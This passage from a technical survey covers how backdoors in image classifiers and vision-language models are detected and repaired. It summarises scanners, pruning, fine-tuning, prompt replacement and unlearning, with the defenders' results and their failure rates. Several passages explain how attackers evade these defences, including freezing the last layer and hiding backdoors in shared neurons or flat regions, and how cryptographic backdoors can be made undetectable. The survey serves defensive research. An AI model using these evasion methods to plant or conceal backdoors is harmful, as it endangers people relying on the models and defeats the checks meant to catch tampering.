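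DeBackdoor's fixed threshold is a weakness. In one set of sign classifiers, an input-dependent backdoor moved each class to a different wrong class. The best triggers DeBackdoor found had an average smoothed ASR of 59%, compared with 10% in clean models. A developer with several clean models for comparison would see the gap, but a developer with only a single model and a 95% threshold would miss many of these backdoors.

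DeBackdoor searches only for the trigger types on its list, which is why Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software. It can still detect a backdoor whose trigger only resembles a listed type. In one set of models, the trigger was a natural feature, such as a green meadow behind a ram. DeBackdoor detected the backdoor in every one of these models, while Neural Cleanse detected none.

On one graphics processor, the patch search took about a minute per class for a traffic-sign model, or 43 minutes for all 43 classes. Searching every pair of classes at that speed would take about 30 hours. For a clinic that uses a vendor's online product, the number of queries may matter more than computing time. The standard search runs 10,000 steps of 32 images for each class, so testing a two-class model for a single trigger type would take 640,000 images, or over a week at one image per second.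 The product would also have to return scores as well as a diagnosis.

### Reading the weights

Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, take a much faster approach. Their scanner, DFBScanner, reads only the last layer of the network, which calculates the score of class i as

score = wᵢ · h(x) + bᵢ

where h(x) is the earlier layers' description of the image, and wᵢ and bᵢ are the weights and bias for that class. To make triggered images win for the target class, training often enlarges that class's weights or bias, or changes how the weights are spread. The sign of tampering varies with the network and the attack, so the scanner combines up to 62 measurements. It compares the resulting profile with the average for clean models and flags a model that differs too much. It also names the class with the highest score as the likely target.

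Yu and colleagues tested it on 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models. It detected 97.2% of the backdoored ones and wrongly flagged 4.2% of the clean ones, taking about a millisecond per model on an ordinary processor. On the German signs, the rates were 98.4% and 0.7%. Neural Cleanse, on a smaller selection of the same models, detected 45% with 14% false alarms, and needed 73 minutes for a sign model.

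The scanner needs no images, but for these results Yu and colleagues tuned it on 160 clean and 864 backdoored models with matching architectures and training data. A carmaker with one purchased camera unit would not have such a set of models. A repository that hosts thousands of models might not need one, because the researchers also compared models with each other within mostly clean batches. In the batch with the most backdoored sign models, they caught 17 of the 18 backdoored models and flagged none of the 150 clean ones.

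An adaptive attacker can get around the scanner by training a clean model, freezing its last layer and planting the backdoor in the layers before it. This reduced detection on the German signs to 2.5%. It also lowered clean accuracy by about two points and ASR by eight, which seems a small loss for the attacker. Yu and colleagues did test against an adaptive attacker, but Abad and colleagues found that studies almost never do, and that over 73% of the defences they reviewed had been evaluated on handwritten digits or CIFAR-10. The high detection rates are therefore best read as rates for known attacks by someone who does not expect the model to be tested.

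### What a flag is worth

*Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) mistakenly states that a model with an anomaly index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored. The 95% describes how unusual one class's mask would be if mask sizes followed a bell curve. The probability that the model has a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are.

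Suppose 100 of 10,000 models have a backdoor, and a test detects 90% of those while wrongly flagging 5% of the clean models. It will flag 90 backdoored models and 495 clean ones, so only about 15% of the 585 flagged models have a backdoor.

Nobody knows the true share, so the 1% is only an illustration. If the share were 0.1%, fewer than 2% of flagged models would have a backdoor. If it were 10%, which might be reasonable for models from a supplier already under suspicion, two-thirds would.

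Reducing false alarms helps more than catching the last few backdoors. With DFBScanner's 97.2% detection rate and 4.2% false alarm rate, about 19% of flagged models would have a backdoor if 1% of all tested models had one. On their smaller benchmark, Yu and colleagues measured almost the same detection rate with 0.95% false alarms, which would raise that share to about half. But the 0.95% comes from two false alarms among 210 clean models, which is hardly enough data to distinguish a rate of 1% from one of 3%.

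In the main example, an operator who withdrew every flagged sign reader or diagnostic tool would withdraw five or six clean models for each backdoored one. A flag is therefore usually a better reason to test a model further than to withdraw it permanently. If the model can steer or brake the car, a 15% chance of a backdoor may still be too high, and the operator could suspend its control of steering or braking while testing continues. A clinic could have a radiologist read every scan during testing.

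If the flag came from trigger inversion, the next step is to print the recovered trigger, put it on a real sign and see whether the model misreads it. If it does, the owner has a safety problem whether or not anyone planted the trigger. Wang and colleagues make a similar point in defence of their false alarms. This weakens the base-rate argument somewhat, because some of the 495 clean models may have real weaknesses. If the model reads the sign correctly, the test is less informative, because the printer or camera may have spoiled the trigger. A weight scan provides no trigger to print, but it identifies a suspect class, so the owner can start the slower search with that class.

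In the same example, passing the scan lowers the probability of a backdoor from 1% to about 0.1%, but only for the kinds of backdoor that the scan catches 90% of the time. If the attacker froze the last layer and the scan catches 2.5% of such backdoors, the probability after a pass is still about 1%.

### Guarantees, and backdoors that no test can find

*CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) introduced the first detector with a mathematical guarantee. The detector adds random noise to an image from each class and records the model's predictions. If the trigger is small and still works under noise, these predictions tend to drift towards the target class. The detector compares this drift with that of a few clean models of the same architecture, which the defender trains on the clean set. The guarantee covers any successful attack whose trigger is small and noise-resistant enough, and includes a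 probabilistic limit on false alarms.

On the German signs, the detector caught every backdoor whose trigger was a very faint random pattern. The guarantee covered 98% of them, and there were no false alarms. On a set of photographs in 200 classes, the detector caught 72% and the guarantee covered 40%, with a false alarm rate of 10%. The patterns had a total size of at most 0.75, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in colour values. By comparison, if colour values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, a three-by-three-pixel square that shifts each value by 0.5 has a size of 2.6. The guarantee also assumes one trigger and one target class.

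No efficient test can catch every backdoor if some standard assumptions of cryptography hold. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this with two constructions in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The first uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to the model. The checker treats part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and it changes the model's output if the signature is valid.

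Finding an input that activates this backdoor amounts to forging a signature. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proof applies to any model, and trigger inversion fails even with full access to the weights. Someone who inspects the weights might still notice the signature checker, because the construction does not hide it. In an image, the signature could sit in the lowest bits of the pixels. A camera would probably scramble those bits, so the attack suits stored scans better than road signs. Goldwasser and colleagues note that error-correcting codes could make it less fragile.

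The second construction hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. The network has one hidden layer, whose weights the developer normally draws at random and leaves untrained. The attacker instead draws them from a distribution that looks random but contains a secret direction, and adding that secret to an input flips the answer. Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about finding short vectors in lattices, which are high-dimensional grids. Some modern encryption also relies on the difficulty of these problems. A variant for another simple network relies on the difficulty of finding a sparse signal in random data.

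Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether such a hidden backdoor would survive training in a modern vision model, where all of the many layers are trained. Both constructions also require an attacker who builds the model or controls its random numbers, so someone who can only add pictures to a training set cannot use them. Still, the first result means that a buyer who distrusts the supplier cannot prove a model clean by querying it.

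### Removing what nobody can find

The owner may be able to remove a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to handwashing, which removes germs without anyone seeing them. Their defense starts from an old method for correcting faulty programs.

Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100, keeping only the last two digits. It gives wrong answers to a random 15% of questions, and an attacker has made sure that 17 + 25 is one of them. The user picks a random number, say 60, and asks for 17 + 60, which is 77, and 25 − 60, which is 65 modulo 100. The user then asks for 77 + 65 and gets 42, without ever asking for 17 + 25. Each of the three answers has a 15% chance of being wrong, so the result is right at least 55% of the time. Repeating this with many random numbers and taking the majority result makes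 an error very unlikely.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that similar methods work for some machine-learning models, without access to the weights or any assumption about what the attacker did to them. The correct answers for the task must be close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few inputs. The method must also suit the distribution of the inputs. It guarantees an answer essentially the same as a clean model would give, with good average accuracy, so individual answers can still be wrong.

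Recognising a stop sign or pneumonia from raw pixels seems to require a function very different from a linear function or a shallow decision tree. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models in future. Fine-Pruning and many later repair methods also try to remove a backdoor without first finding its trigger, but they have no comparable proof.

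## Repair by pruning, fine-tuning and prompt replacement

A repair method without a proof depends on an assumption about where the backdoor sits. In pruning, the defender assumes that it occupies certain neurons, which they can delete. In fine-tuning, they train the model a little further on the clean set, assuming that this will remove its response to the trigger but preserve its performance on the task. In a vision-language model, the defender can also leave the weights unchanged and learn a new prompt. Each assumption holds for only some attacks, and the defender usually can't tell whether theirs does, because they can measure only clean accuracy.

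### Deleting quiet neurons

Fine-Pruning builds on the discovery that the backdoored stop-sign detector had neurons that activated only when the trigger was in view. Liu and colleagues run the clean set through the network and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, the final stage that detects local features in the image. They delete neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest average output, and check clean accuracy after each deletion until it has fallen by about four points. Then they train the remaining network on the clean set to recover the lost accuracy.

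The first deletions have no effect, because those neurons respond to neither clean nor triggered images. The backdoor neurons are deleted next, and the attack success rate (ASR) collapses while clean accuracy barely changes. Further deletions then reduce clean accuracy. In three test models, for traffic signs, faces and spoken digits, the ASR collapsed when 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been deleted. A defender can't observe this collapse, but a drop in clean accuracy suggests that the backdoor neurons have already been deleted.

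An attacker can defeat pruning by training the backdoor into the same neurons that perform the normal task. Liu and colleagues did this by training a clean network, deleting its dormant neurons and training the smaller network on poisoned data, so that the remaining neurons had to learn both the task and the backdoor. A buyer would notice a network of the wrong size, so they then restored the deleted neurons, with lowered biases to keep them dormant. A defender who prunes this network removes these restored neurons first. On the face-recognition model, clean accuracy fell below 23% before pruning stopped the backdoor.

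Fine-tuning helps when a backdoor shares neurons with the model's normal task, because clean images activate those neurons and training changes their weights. In the ordinary attack, the backdoor uses neurons that output zero on every clean image. Their gradient is then zero, so training on clean images does not change their weights. Liu and colleagues therefore recommend always doing both pruning and fine-tuning.

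The Post-it attack that Liu and colleagues reproduced on a traffic-sign detector had no target class, so the ASR here is the share of its accuracy that the detector loses when the note is present. Fine-tuning alone reduced the ASR from 99% to 92%, and Fine-Pruning reduced it to 29%. Against the version with decoys, fine-tuning reduced it from 90% to 42% and Fine-Pruning to 37%. Clean accuracy rose slightly in every case. Even after these repairs, a Post-it note could still often fool a carmaker's detector. Liu and colleagues point out that this attack is harder to defend against because any misreading counts as a success for the attacker.

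Triggers that cover the whole image are harder to remove. Wei, Liu and Zha (2024), in *Backdoor Mitigation by Distance-Driven Detoxification*, tested Fine-Pruning on CIFAR-10 and found that it left an attack success rate of 99% when the trigger was a picture blended faintly over each image. For an input-dependent backdoor, it reduced the rate to 0.04%. Presumably the blended pattern activates neurons that clean images also activate.

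### Deleting neurons that are easy to provoke

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, look for a different sign of a backdoor. They change each neuron's weights and bias by a limited percentage, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on clean images. Backdoored models start to fail at smaller changes than clean models do, and they assign most of the images they get wrong to the target class, even though no trigger is present. Apparently, a small change to the weights and bias is enough to activate a backdoor neuron that is otherwise inactive on clean images.

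Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) uses this to choose which neurons to delete. It gives every neuron a mask m between 0 and 1 and solves

min over m of [ α · L(m·w, b) + (1 − α) · max over δ, ξ of L((m + δ)·w, (1 + ξ)·b) ]

Here w and b are the network's weights and biases, and L is the loss on the clean set. The relative changes δ and ξ must lie between −ε and ε, and α balances the two terms. The first term keeps the masked network accurate. The second finds the most damaging changes and favors masks that keep the network accurate despite them, which lowering the mask values of neurons sensitive to such changes achieves.

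All masks start at 1. In each round, ANP draws random changes, makes them more damaging with one gradient step, and adjusts the masks slightly to reduce the combined loss. After 2,000 rounds, the defender deletes every neuron whose mask is below 0.2 and leaves the other weights unchanged. Many networks rescale each layer's output, which would cancel changes to the weights, so in those networks Wu and Wang alter the rescaling parameters instead.

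Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) can work with a small clean set because it selects neurons to prune instead of retraining the weights. ResNet-18, a common image network, has only 4,810 neurons but about 11 million weights. With 500 clean images from CIFAR-10, ANP reduced the attack success rate below 1% for five of six attacks and to 4% for the sixth. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.5 percentage points.

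ANP's results depend on the limit ε and the number of gradient steps used to find damaging changes. The table shows Wu and Wang's results for a blended trigger as they varied these two settings.

| Limit ε | Steps | Neurons deleted | ASR (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 65.2 | 93.6 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 0.9 | 92.7 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 0.5 | 93.4 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 31.3 | 94.3 |

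The last setting deleted the most neurons but left nearly a third of the attacks working. Wu and Wang explain that when the perturbation is large, too many neurons look suspicious and ANP can no longer pick out the right ones. This setting also has the highest clean accuracy in the table, so a defender choosing by clean accuracy would prefer it to the two that worked.

Wu and Wang suggest tuning ANP on a model that the defender has deliberately backdoored with a known attack. In their tests, settings chosen this way also worked against other attacks. That may not be reliable, since Wei and colleagues found that a blended-trigger attack still had an ASR of 85% after ANP on the same dataset, even with five times as many clean images.

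### Why plain fine-tuning stays close to the backdoor

A defender who knew the trigger could fine-tune the weights θ to minimise

L_clean(θ) − L_backdoor(θ)

where L_backdoor is low when triggered images produce the target class. Without the trigger, the defender can calculate only the first term. Nothing in it discourages the backdoor.

Wei and colleagues examined what this does to the weights. They fine-tuned four backdoored models and then measured both losses along a straight line from the old weights θ₀ to the fine-tuned weights θ₁, and as far again beyond:

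θ(t) = θ₀ + t · (θ₁ − θ₀), with t from 0 to 2

Between t = 0 and t = 1, the clean loss fell steadily, but the backdoor loss stayed low for every attack except the simple patch. Slightly past t = 1, the backdoor loss rose sharply while the clean loss hardly changed. So fine-tuning had moved the weights in a useful direction but stopped too early. A lack of data does not explain this, because fine-tuning in this experiment used all the available clean images.

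Their explanation treats the backdoored weights as the bottom of a valley in the backdoor loss. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss rises roughly with the square of the distance:

L_backdoor(θ(t)) − L_backdoor(θ₀) ≈ (t² / 2) · dᵀHd

where d is θ₁ − θ₀ and the matrix H describes how steeply the valley curves. Going twice as far raises the loss about four times as much. But if the valley is nearly flat in the direction of travel, dᵀHd is close to zero and the weights can move a long way without losing the backdoor. An attacker can try to arrange this in advance.

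### Pushing the weights further away

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), from 2021, first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on the clean set. Song and colleagues describe NAD as using this copy as a teacher and transferring its attention patterns to the backdoored model, the student. An attention pattern shows which parts of an image a layer responds to most strongly. The training loss is the usual clean loss plus a penalty for differences between the two models' patterns. If the teacher ignores the sticker on a stop sign, the student should learn to ignore it too.

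NAD's weak point is its teacher, which comes from plain fine-tuning. If the teacher still responds to the trigger, it can do little to remove that response from the student. In the CIFAR-10 tests of Wei and colleagues, the blended trigger still had an attack success rate (ASR) of 96% after plain fine-tuning and 98% after NAD.

Sharpness-aware fine-tuning (FT-SAM), from 2023, reduces the highest clean loss within a small distance of the current weights at each step, rather than the loss at the weights themselves. The weights therefore settle in a region where small changes do little damage. Wu and Wang found that small changes easily disrupt backdoored models, so FT-SAM should tend to move the weights out of the backdoored region. It reduced the ASR of the blended trigger to 12%.

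Feature shift tuning (FST), also from 2023, adds a term to the clean loss that pushes the final classifier's weights away from their backdoored values. The features from the earlier layers then have to change to keep the clean predictions right, which can break the link between the trigger and the target class.

Distance-Driven Detoxification (D3), the method of Wei and colleagues, goes furthest in this direction by making distance the goal:

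maximise d(θₛ, θ₀,ₛ) subject to L_clean(θ) ≤ ε

The subscript s marks the selected weights whose distance counts, and d is the distance between their new and old values. Checking the limit on clean loss at every step would be expensive, so in practice D3 minimises

−d(θₛ, θ₀,ₛ) + λ · max(0, L_clean(θ) − ε)

The second term is zero while the clean loss stays within the limit. With ε at 0.1, the limit corresponds to roughly 90% confidence in the correct class. Above the limit, the penalty grows in proportion to λ.

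D3 measures distance from the old weights only in the network's linear layers, which include the final classifier, because moving every weight far would make the network memorise the small clean set. It also keeps the overall size of those weights fixed. Otherwise, D3 could double all the weights in the last layer, which would count as a long move but leave the ranking of the classes unchanged.

With 2,500 clean images, D3 reduced the ASR of the blended trigger from 99.9% to 0.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 93.5% to 92.3%. Wei and colleagues report similarly strong results on German traffic signs. D3 takes little longer than plain fine-tuning. It also worked with 2,500 computer-generated images, leaving an ASR of about 1% or less for three attacks. This could help a clinic that has few images it can trust, provided that the image generator was trained on trustworthy data.

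Choosing λ carries the same risk as choosing ANP's settings. On the model with the blended trigger, raising λ from 10 to 40 improved clean accuracy by half a point but increased the ASR from 0.2% to 23%, and the defender would see only the accuracy gain. Overall accuracy can also hide damage to individual classes. In one test by Song and colleagues, D3 slightly improved overall clean accuracy while one class lost at least 24 points.

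Wei and colleagues then tested D3 against an attacker who flattens the valley by planting the backdoor with sharpness-aware training. With the flattest version of the blended backdoor, plain fine-tuning left an ASR of 82%, FT-SAM left 92% and D3 left 3%. FT-SAM probably failed because it moves weights toward flat regions, and these weights already lay in one.

This is good evidence that the defense withstands one adaptive attacker. A stronger attacker would hide the backdoor in the earlier layers, so that a stop sign with a sticker has the same internal description as a genuine speed-limit sign. Changing only the final classifier cannot separate two images with identical descriptions. D3 does allow the earlier layers to change, but its objective doesn't reward changing them.

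### Replacing an infected prompt

The obvious way to repair an infected prompt, such as the one in *BAPLe*, is to learn a new one. In *BAPLe++*, Khan, Nawaz and colleagues test a version of this called DePLe (Defense via Prompt Learning).

These models classify an X-ray by comparing it with text. An image encoder turns the X-ray into a vector, and a text encoder turns the learned prompt followed by each class name into a vector for that class. The model picks the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. An infected prompt shifts the class vectors so that images containing the trigger are closest to the target class.

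DePLe keeps the infected prompt as a marker of where the new class vectors should not go. It starts a fresh prompt and trains it on the clean set to minimise

L_ce − L_fd, where L_fd = (1/c) · Σ ‖g(t′ᵢ) − g(tᵢ)‖²

L_ce is the usual classification loss. In L_fd, c is the number of classes, g is the frozen text encoder, and t′ᵢ and tᵢ are the texts for class i with the infected prompt and the new prompt. Minimising the difference trains the new prompt to classify correctly and to produce text vectors far from the infected ones. All the vectors have length 1, so L_fd cannot exceed 4, which limits how much the distance term can lower the total loss.

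Khan and colleagues tested DePLe on four models with 32 clean images per class. MedCLIP and BioMedCLIP classified three sets of chest X-rays, and two pathology models, PLIP and QuiltNet, classified three sets of tissue images. They compared DePLe with four methods that alter the image before it reaches the model and need no training: blurring, JPEG compression, feature squeezing (here a filter that smooths away fine detail) and pixel deflection, which replaces some pixels with nearby ones. The table gives percentages, and its third column shows whichever of the four methods had the lowest ASR.

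| Model and images | ASR, no defence | ASR, best alteration | ASR, DePLe | Clean accuracy, no defence | Clean accuracy, DePLe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedCLIP, Covid | 99.6 | 52.2 | 5.1 | 81.3 | 83.3 |
| MedCLIP, RSNA | 99.5 | 31.8 | 33.4 | 61.0 | 68.0 |
| MedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.1 | 47.6 | 19.2 | 47.2 | 50.5 |
| BioMedCLIP, Covid | 100.0 | 56.8 | 54.4 | 84.1 | 83.4 |
| BioMedCLIP, RSNA | 99.9 | 51.4 | 30.8 | 63.6 | 57.7 |
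| BioMedCLIP, MIMIC | 99.6 | 53.9 | 42.5 | 36.8 | 35.9 |
| PLIP, Kather | 98.2 | 42.6 | 21.2 | 87.8 | 94.3 |
| PLIP, PanNuke | 96.4 | 74.2 | 46.6 | 83.4 | 83.7 |
| PLIP, DigestPath | 96.8 | 87.4 | 36.9 | 90.2 | 90.7 |
| QuiltNet, Kather | 95.5 | 45.3 | 66.6 | 89.3 | 96.2 |
| QuiltNet, PanNuke | 90.5 | 68.7 | 51.6 | 81.0 | 86.9 |
| QuiltNet, DigestPath | 82.0 | 60.2 | 66.4 | 90.3 | 90.5 |

DePLe had the lowest ASR in nine of the twelve cases and improved clean accuracy in nine. On MedCLIP with RSNA images, pixel deflection had a slightly lower ASR but nearly halved clean accuracy. But the average ASR after DePLe was about 40%, and in four cases the trigger worked more than half the time. The best result by far was an ASR of 5%, for MedCLIP on Covid X-rays, and a hospital could not assume that its own model would do as well.

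Part of the remainder may not come from a backdoor. The ASR also counts images that the model would have mistaken for the target class anyway. The noise in the trigger may also work partly as an adversarial example against the image encoder, and a new prompt does not change the encoder.

It is also unclear how much the infected prompt contributes to the repair. The natural comparison is a new prompt trained on the clean set with L_ce alone. Khan and colleagues found that the gains in clean accuracy disappeared with such a prompt, but they do not report its ASR. A hospital that threw the old prompt away might do nearly as well, or much worse.

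Moving a suspect prompt to a different model is not a safe substitute for repair. When Khan and colleagues transferred the prompt and noise from MedCLIP to BioMedCLIP, the attack stayed within ten percentage points of one made for BioMedCLIP. It weakened considerably when they transferred from BioMedCLIP to MedCLIP. They leave the study of attackers who know about DePLe to future work.

### Using prompts against a backdoor in the weights

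Prompts can also compensate for a backdoor in the model itself. In *Neural Antidote*, Kong, Fang and colleagues (2025) work with CLIP, a general vision-language model that OpenAI trained on about 400 million image-text pairs. They noticed that a trigger moves an image's vector close to the target class, but that triggered images still form their own cluster, some way from genuine members of the class. With better-placed class vectors, the boundary between classes could run between the two clusters.

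Their method learns a separate prompt for each class in two nested loops. The inner loop imitates a trigger. For each clean image v, it takes the most similar wrong class y′ as a stand-in for the unknown target, picks the image v⁺ of that class that lies farthest away, and searches for a small noise pattern δ that minimises

s(v + δ, v) − s(v + δ, v⁺)

where s is the similarity between two images' vectors. The noise therefore makes the image look less like itself to the model and more like the wrong class.

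The outer loop adjusts the prompts to resist that noise. It adds two terms to the usual classification loss. The first, −log(1 − p), grows steeply as p, the model's confidence that the noisy image belongs to y′, approaches 1. The second penalises differences between the predictions for the noisy and clean images, and has more weight when the model is confident of the correct class for the clean image.

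The target class in these tests was "banana", but the most similar wrong class for a photograph of a dog is presumably more often another breed. The method may therefore work more by strengthening the boundaries between classes in general than by finding the trigger.

Across the seven attacks tested, class-wise prompts cut the average ASR from 85% to 0.4%, and average clean accuracy stayed at 58.9%. The hardest attack was BadCLIP, which optimises its trigger specifically for CLIP. Fine-tuning the whole model left BadCLIP's ASR at 96%, while class-wise prompts reduced it to 0.5%. Longer prompts generally made the model harder to attack but less accurate. Against BadCLIP, increasing the number of learned tokens per class from one to sixteen lowered the ASR from 3.4% to 0.4% and clean accuracy from 60% to 56%.

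Kong and colleagues used 16 labelled images per class, or 16,000 across the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. At the same rate, a two-class X-ray model would need only 32 images, which may not give the same protection.

Because the weights don't change, the backdoor remains in the image encoder. If the owner later uses the encoder with other prompts, for instance to search an archive for similar scans, the repair does not apply. The method also depends on the gap between triggered images and genuine members of the target class. If an attacker closed that gap, no boundary could separate the two.

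### Removing hijacked directions

Some newer vision-language models write whole sentences about an image. Their owners often fine-tune only a small adapter that connects the image encoder to a language model. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions*, compared how clean and poisoned training change the adapter's weights. Most of the change was the same, but poisoned training also moved the weights in a few directions that clean training did not.

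Their repair, OrthoPurify, needs the suspect weights W, the original weights from before adaptation and a few clean examples. It has four steps:

1. Subtract the original weights from W to get the update, ΔW. Find the ten directions that carry most of the update, using singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix into ranked components.
2. Train the original weights on the clean examples for eight steps, and find the ten main directions of that update too. This stands in for the clean model that the defender doesn't have.
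3. Measure the angles between the two sets of directions. An angle near 0° means that both updates share a direction, and one near 90° means that it appears only in the suspect update. Treat any direction above 50° as hijacked.
4. Collect the hijacked directions in a matrix D and remove them: W_repaired = W − ΔW·D·Dᵀ.

If one row of the update is (3, 4) and the hijacked direction is (0, 1), the last step subtracts (0, 4) and leaves (3, 0), so the model keeps what it learned along the other direction.

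Eight training steps are far too few to finish adapting the model, but they are enough to show the direction in which clean training would move it. After only two steps, the hijacked directions found with the briefly trained model closely matched those found with a properly trained clean model.

Yang and colleagues tested the repair against six attacks on two models, LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen3-VL, in captioning images and answering questions about them. In all 24 combinations, the repair reduced the attack success rate to 0% on 512 test images, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Most clean scores changed little, although one fell from 70.2 to 61.4. The repair used 64 clean examples and took 46 seconds on one graphics processor.

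The methods designed for classifiers did much worse on these models. Fine-Pruning worked against only some attacks, and ANP left the ASR above 94% in every test on Qwen3-VL.

A control experiment supports the explanation. When Yang and colleagues removed the same number of directions, chosen at random from the ten, the average ASR was between 37% and 71%, depending on the attack. The method fails if it compares too few directions, and several backdoors survived when it compared three instead of ten.

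Yang and colleagues also tested OrthoPurify against an attacker who penalises any change outside the directions of clean training. It still reduced the ASR to 0%, but the defender had lowered the threshold from 50° to 20° in response. They recommend using the lowest threshold that preserves clean performance, which a defender can find without knowing about the attack. Repairing models that had no backdoor largely preserved their clean performance, so an owner could apply OrthoPurify as a precaution.

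These tests used everyday photographs, and the attacker's output was "you have been hacked lol", a phrase that no normal caption contains. A backdoor in a radiology model would more likely produce an ordinary sentence such as "no sign of pneumonia", and its directions might be harder to separate from legitimate ones. One result suggests that the method can also work against backdoors that produce ordinary answers. On a CLIP model that classified ImageNet photographs, it reduced the ASR from 95% to 0% with no loss of accuracy.

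OrthoPurify's need for the original weights is a bigger restriction. A hospital that downloads a public model and pays a firm to adapt it has the original weights, but the buyer of a finished product may not. If the public model already contained the backdoor, subtracting its weights would remove the backdoor from the comparison, and OrthoPurify would find nothing to repair.

### What each method requires

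Every method here needs access to the model's weights or at least its gradients. A clinic that sends scans to a vendor's online product would have to ask the vendor to repair the model. The computing requirements in the table come from different models and hardware, so they give only a rough idea. The CIFAR-10 figures are for small classifiers, while LLaVA has seven billion weights.

| Method | Access needed | Clean data in tests | Computing cost | Characteristic failure |
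|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | All weights | 500 to 2,500 images (CIFAR-10) | 24 minutes on CIFAR-10, 29 on LLaVA | Backdoor shares busy neurons with the task |
| ANP | All weights | 500 images (CIFAR-10) | 4 minutes on CIFAR-10, 2.6 hours on LLaVA | Wrong search settings leave the backdoor in place |
| NAD | All weights | 2,500 images (CIFAR-10) | Two rounds of fine-tuning | Teacher keeps the backdoor |
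| FT-SAM | All weights | 2,500 images (CIFAR-10) | About twice the gradient calculations of plain fine-tuning | Attacker plants the backdoor in a flat region |
| FST and D3 | All weights | 2,500 images (D3, CIFAR-10) | Little more than plain fine-tuning (D3) | Clean accuracy falls when the clean set is small (D3) |
| DePLe | Gradients and the infected prompt | 32 images per class | Training of one prompt | Trigger still works on some models |
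| Class-wise prompt tuning | Gradients | 16 images per class | 20 passes over the clean set, with a noise search in most of them | Backdoor stays in the image encoder |
| OrthoPurify | Suspect and original weights | 64 examples | 46 seconds on LLaVA | Original model already has the backdoor |

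## Repair by unlearning the trigger

Plain fine-tuning often leaves a backdoor in place because clean images do not activate it. To unlearn the trigger, the defender adds images that do activate the backdoor, labels them correctly and trains the model on them briefly, so that the trigger no longer causes it to predict the target class. Producing these images is difficult because the defender does not know the trigger.

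### A recovered trigger

If trigger inversion has already found a mask m and a pattern Δ, the defender can stamp the pattern on some clean images and minimise

Σ L(f(x), y) + Σ L(f((1 − m)·x + m·Δ), y)

The first sum covers the plain images and the second covers the stamped ones. In both, y is the true label.

Suppose the owner of the stop-sign detector has 1,000 clean pictures of signs, and inversion has returned a yellow square. The owner stamps the square on 200 of them, including some stop signs, which keep the label "stop". If the model is 95% confident that a stamped stop sign is a speed-limit sign, it gives "stop" a probability of at most 5%, so the loss on that picture is at least −ln 0.05, or 3.0. A plain stop sign that the model recognises with 95% confidence has a loss of 0.05. The stamped pictures therefore contribute most of the loss at first, and the weights that link the square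 to "speed limit" change most.

To test Neural Cleanse, Wang and colleagues took a tenth of the training data, stamped the reconstructed trigger on a fifth of those images, and retrained the model for one pass. On German traffic signs, this cut the attack success rate (ASR) from 97.4% to 0.1%, while clean accuracy fell from 96.5% to 92.9%. Stamping the real trigger instead worked about equally well. The same amount of training on only clean images left the ASR at 95.7% and lowered clean accuracy to 92.0%. Training on the stamped images evidently removed the backdoor, and the extra training itself probably caused the loss of accuracy.

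The result does not always hold for other networks. In *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) applied Neural Cleanse to another network trained on German traffic signs, and a simple patch trigger still had an attack success rate of 93.6%.

### When the recovered pattern differs from the real one

Inversion might return yellow specks scattered over the whole sign instead of a compact square. The specks also make the model answer "speed limit", so they meet the search criterion. After unlearning, the model may ignore the specks but still misread a sign with a Post-it note. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) attributes failures of Neural Cleanse on some small triggers to recovered patterns that were scattered and too large.

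The defender can easily overlook this failure because they can test the repair only with the recovered pattern. Wang and colleagues saw this in a face-recognition model when they used the recovered pattern to choose which neurons to delete. After they deleted 30% of the neurons in one layer, the recovered pattern worked on only 10.1% of images, but the real trigger still worked on 87.3%. Unlearning reduced the real trigger's success rate to 3.7%. But training on clean images alone reduced it to 10.9%, so this backdoor was unusually easy to remove.

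A model may also have more than one trigger. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions, all with the same target class. One round of inversion and unlearning found and removed only one of them, but three rounds reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5%.

A defender who cannot tell which class is the target can unlearn the pattern recovered for each class. When all 43 classes of German traffic signs had backdoors, too many for the outlier test, this cut the average attack success rate to 2.8%. In two face-recognition models, unlearning the patterns for wrongly flagged classes lowered clean accuracy by less than one percentage point.

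### Searching for a pattern during training

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, combined the search and the training in a method called I-BAU. It solves

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C of (1/n) · Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ) ]

The inner problem is to find one pattern δ, no larger than C, that causes the highest average loss when added to all n clean images. The outer problem is to change the weights θ to reduce that loss. In each round, I-BAU starts with an empty pattern, adjusts it for a few steps to raise the loss, and then updates the weights. It searches for a pattern that makes the correct label unlikely rather than a particular wrong label likely, because the defender does not know the target class.

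Ordinary adversarial training also alternates between attacking the model and repairing it, but it computes separate noise for each image. A fixed trigger works on many images, so a single pattern shared across images resembles it more closely.

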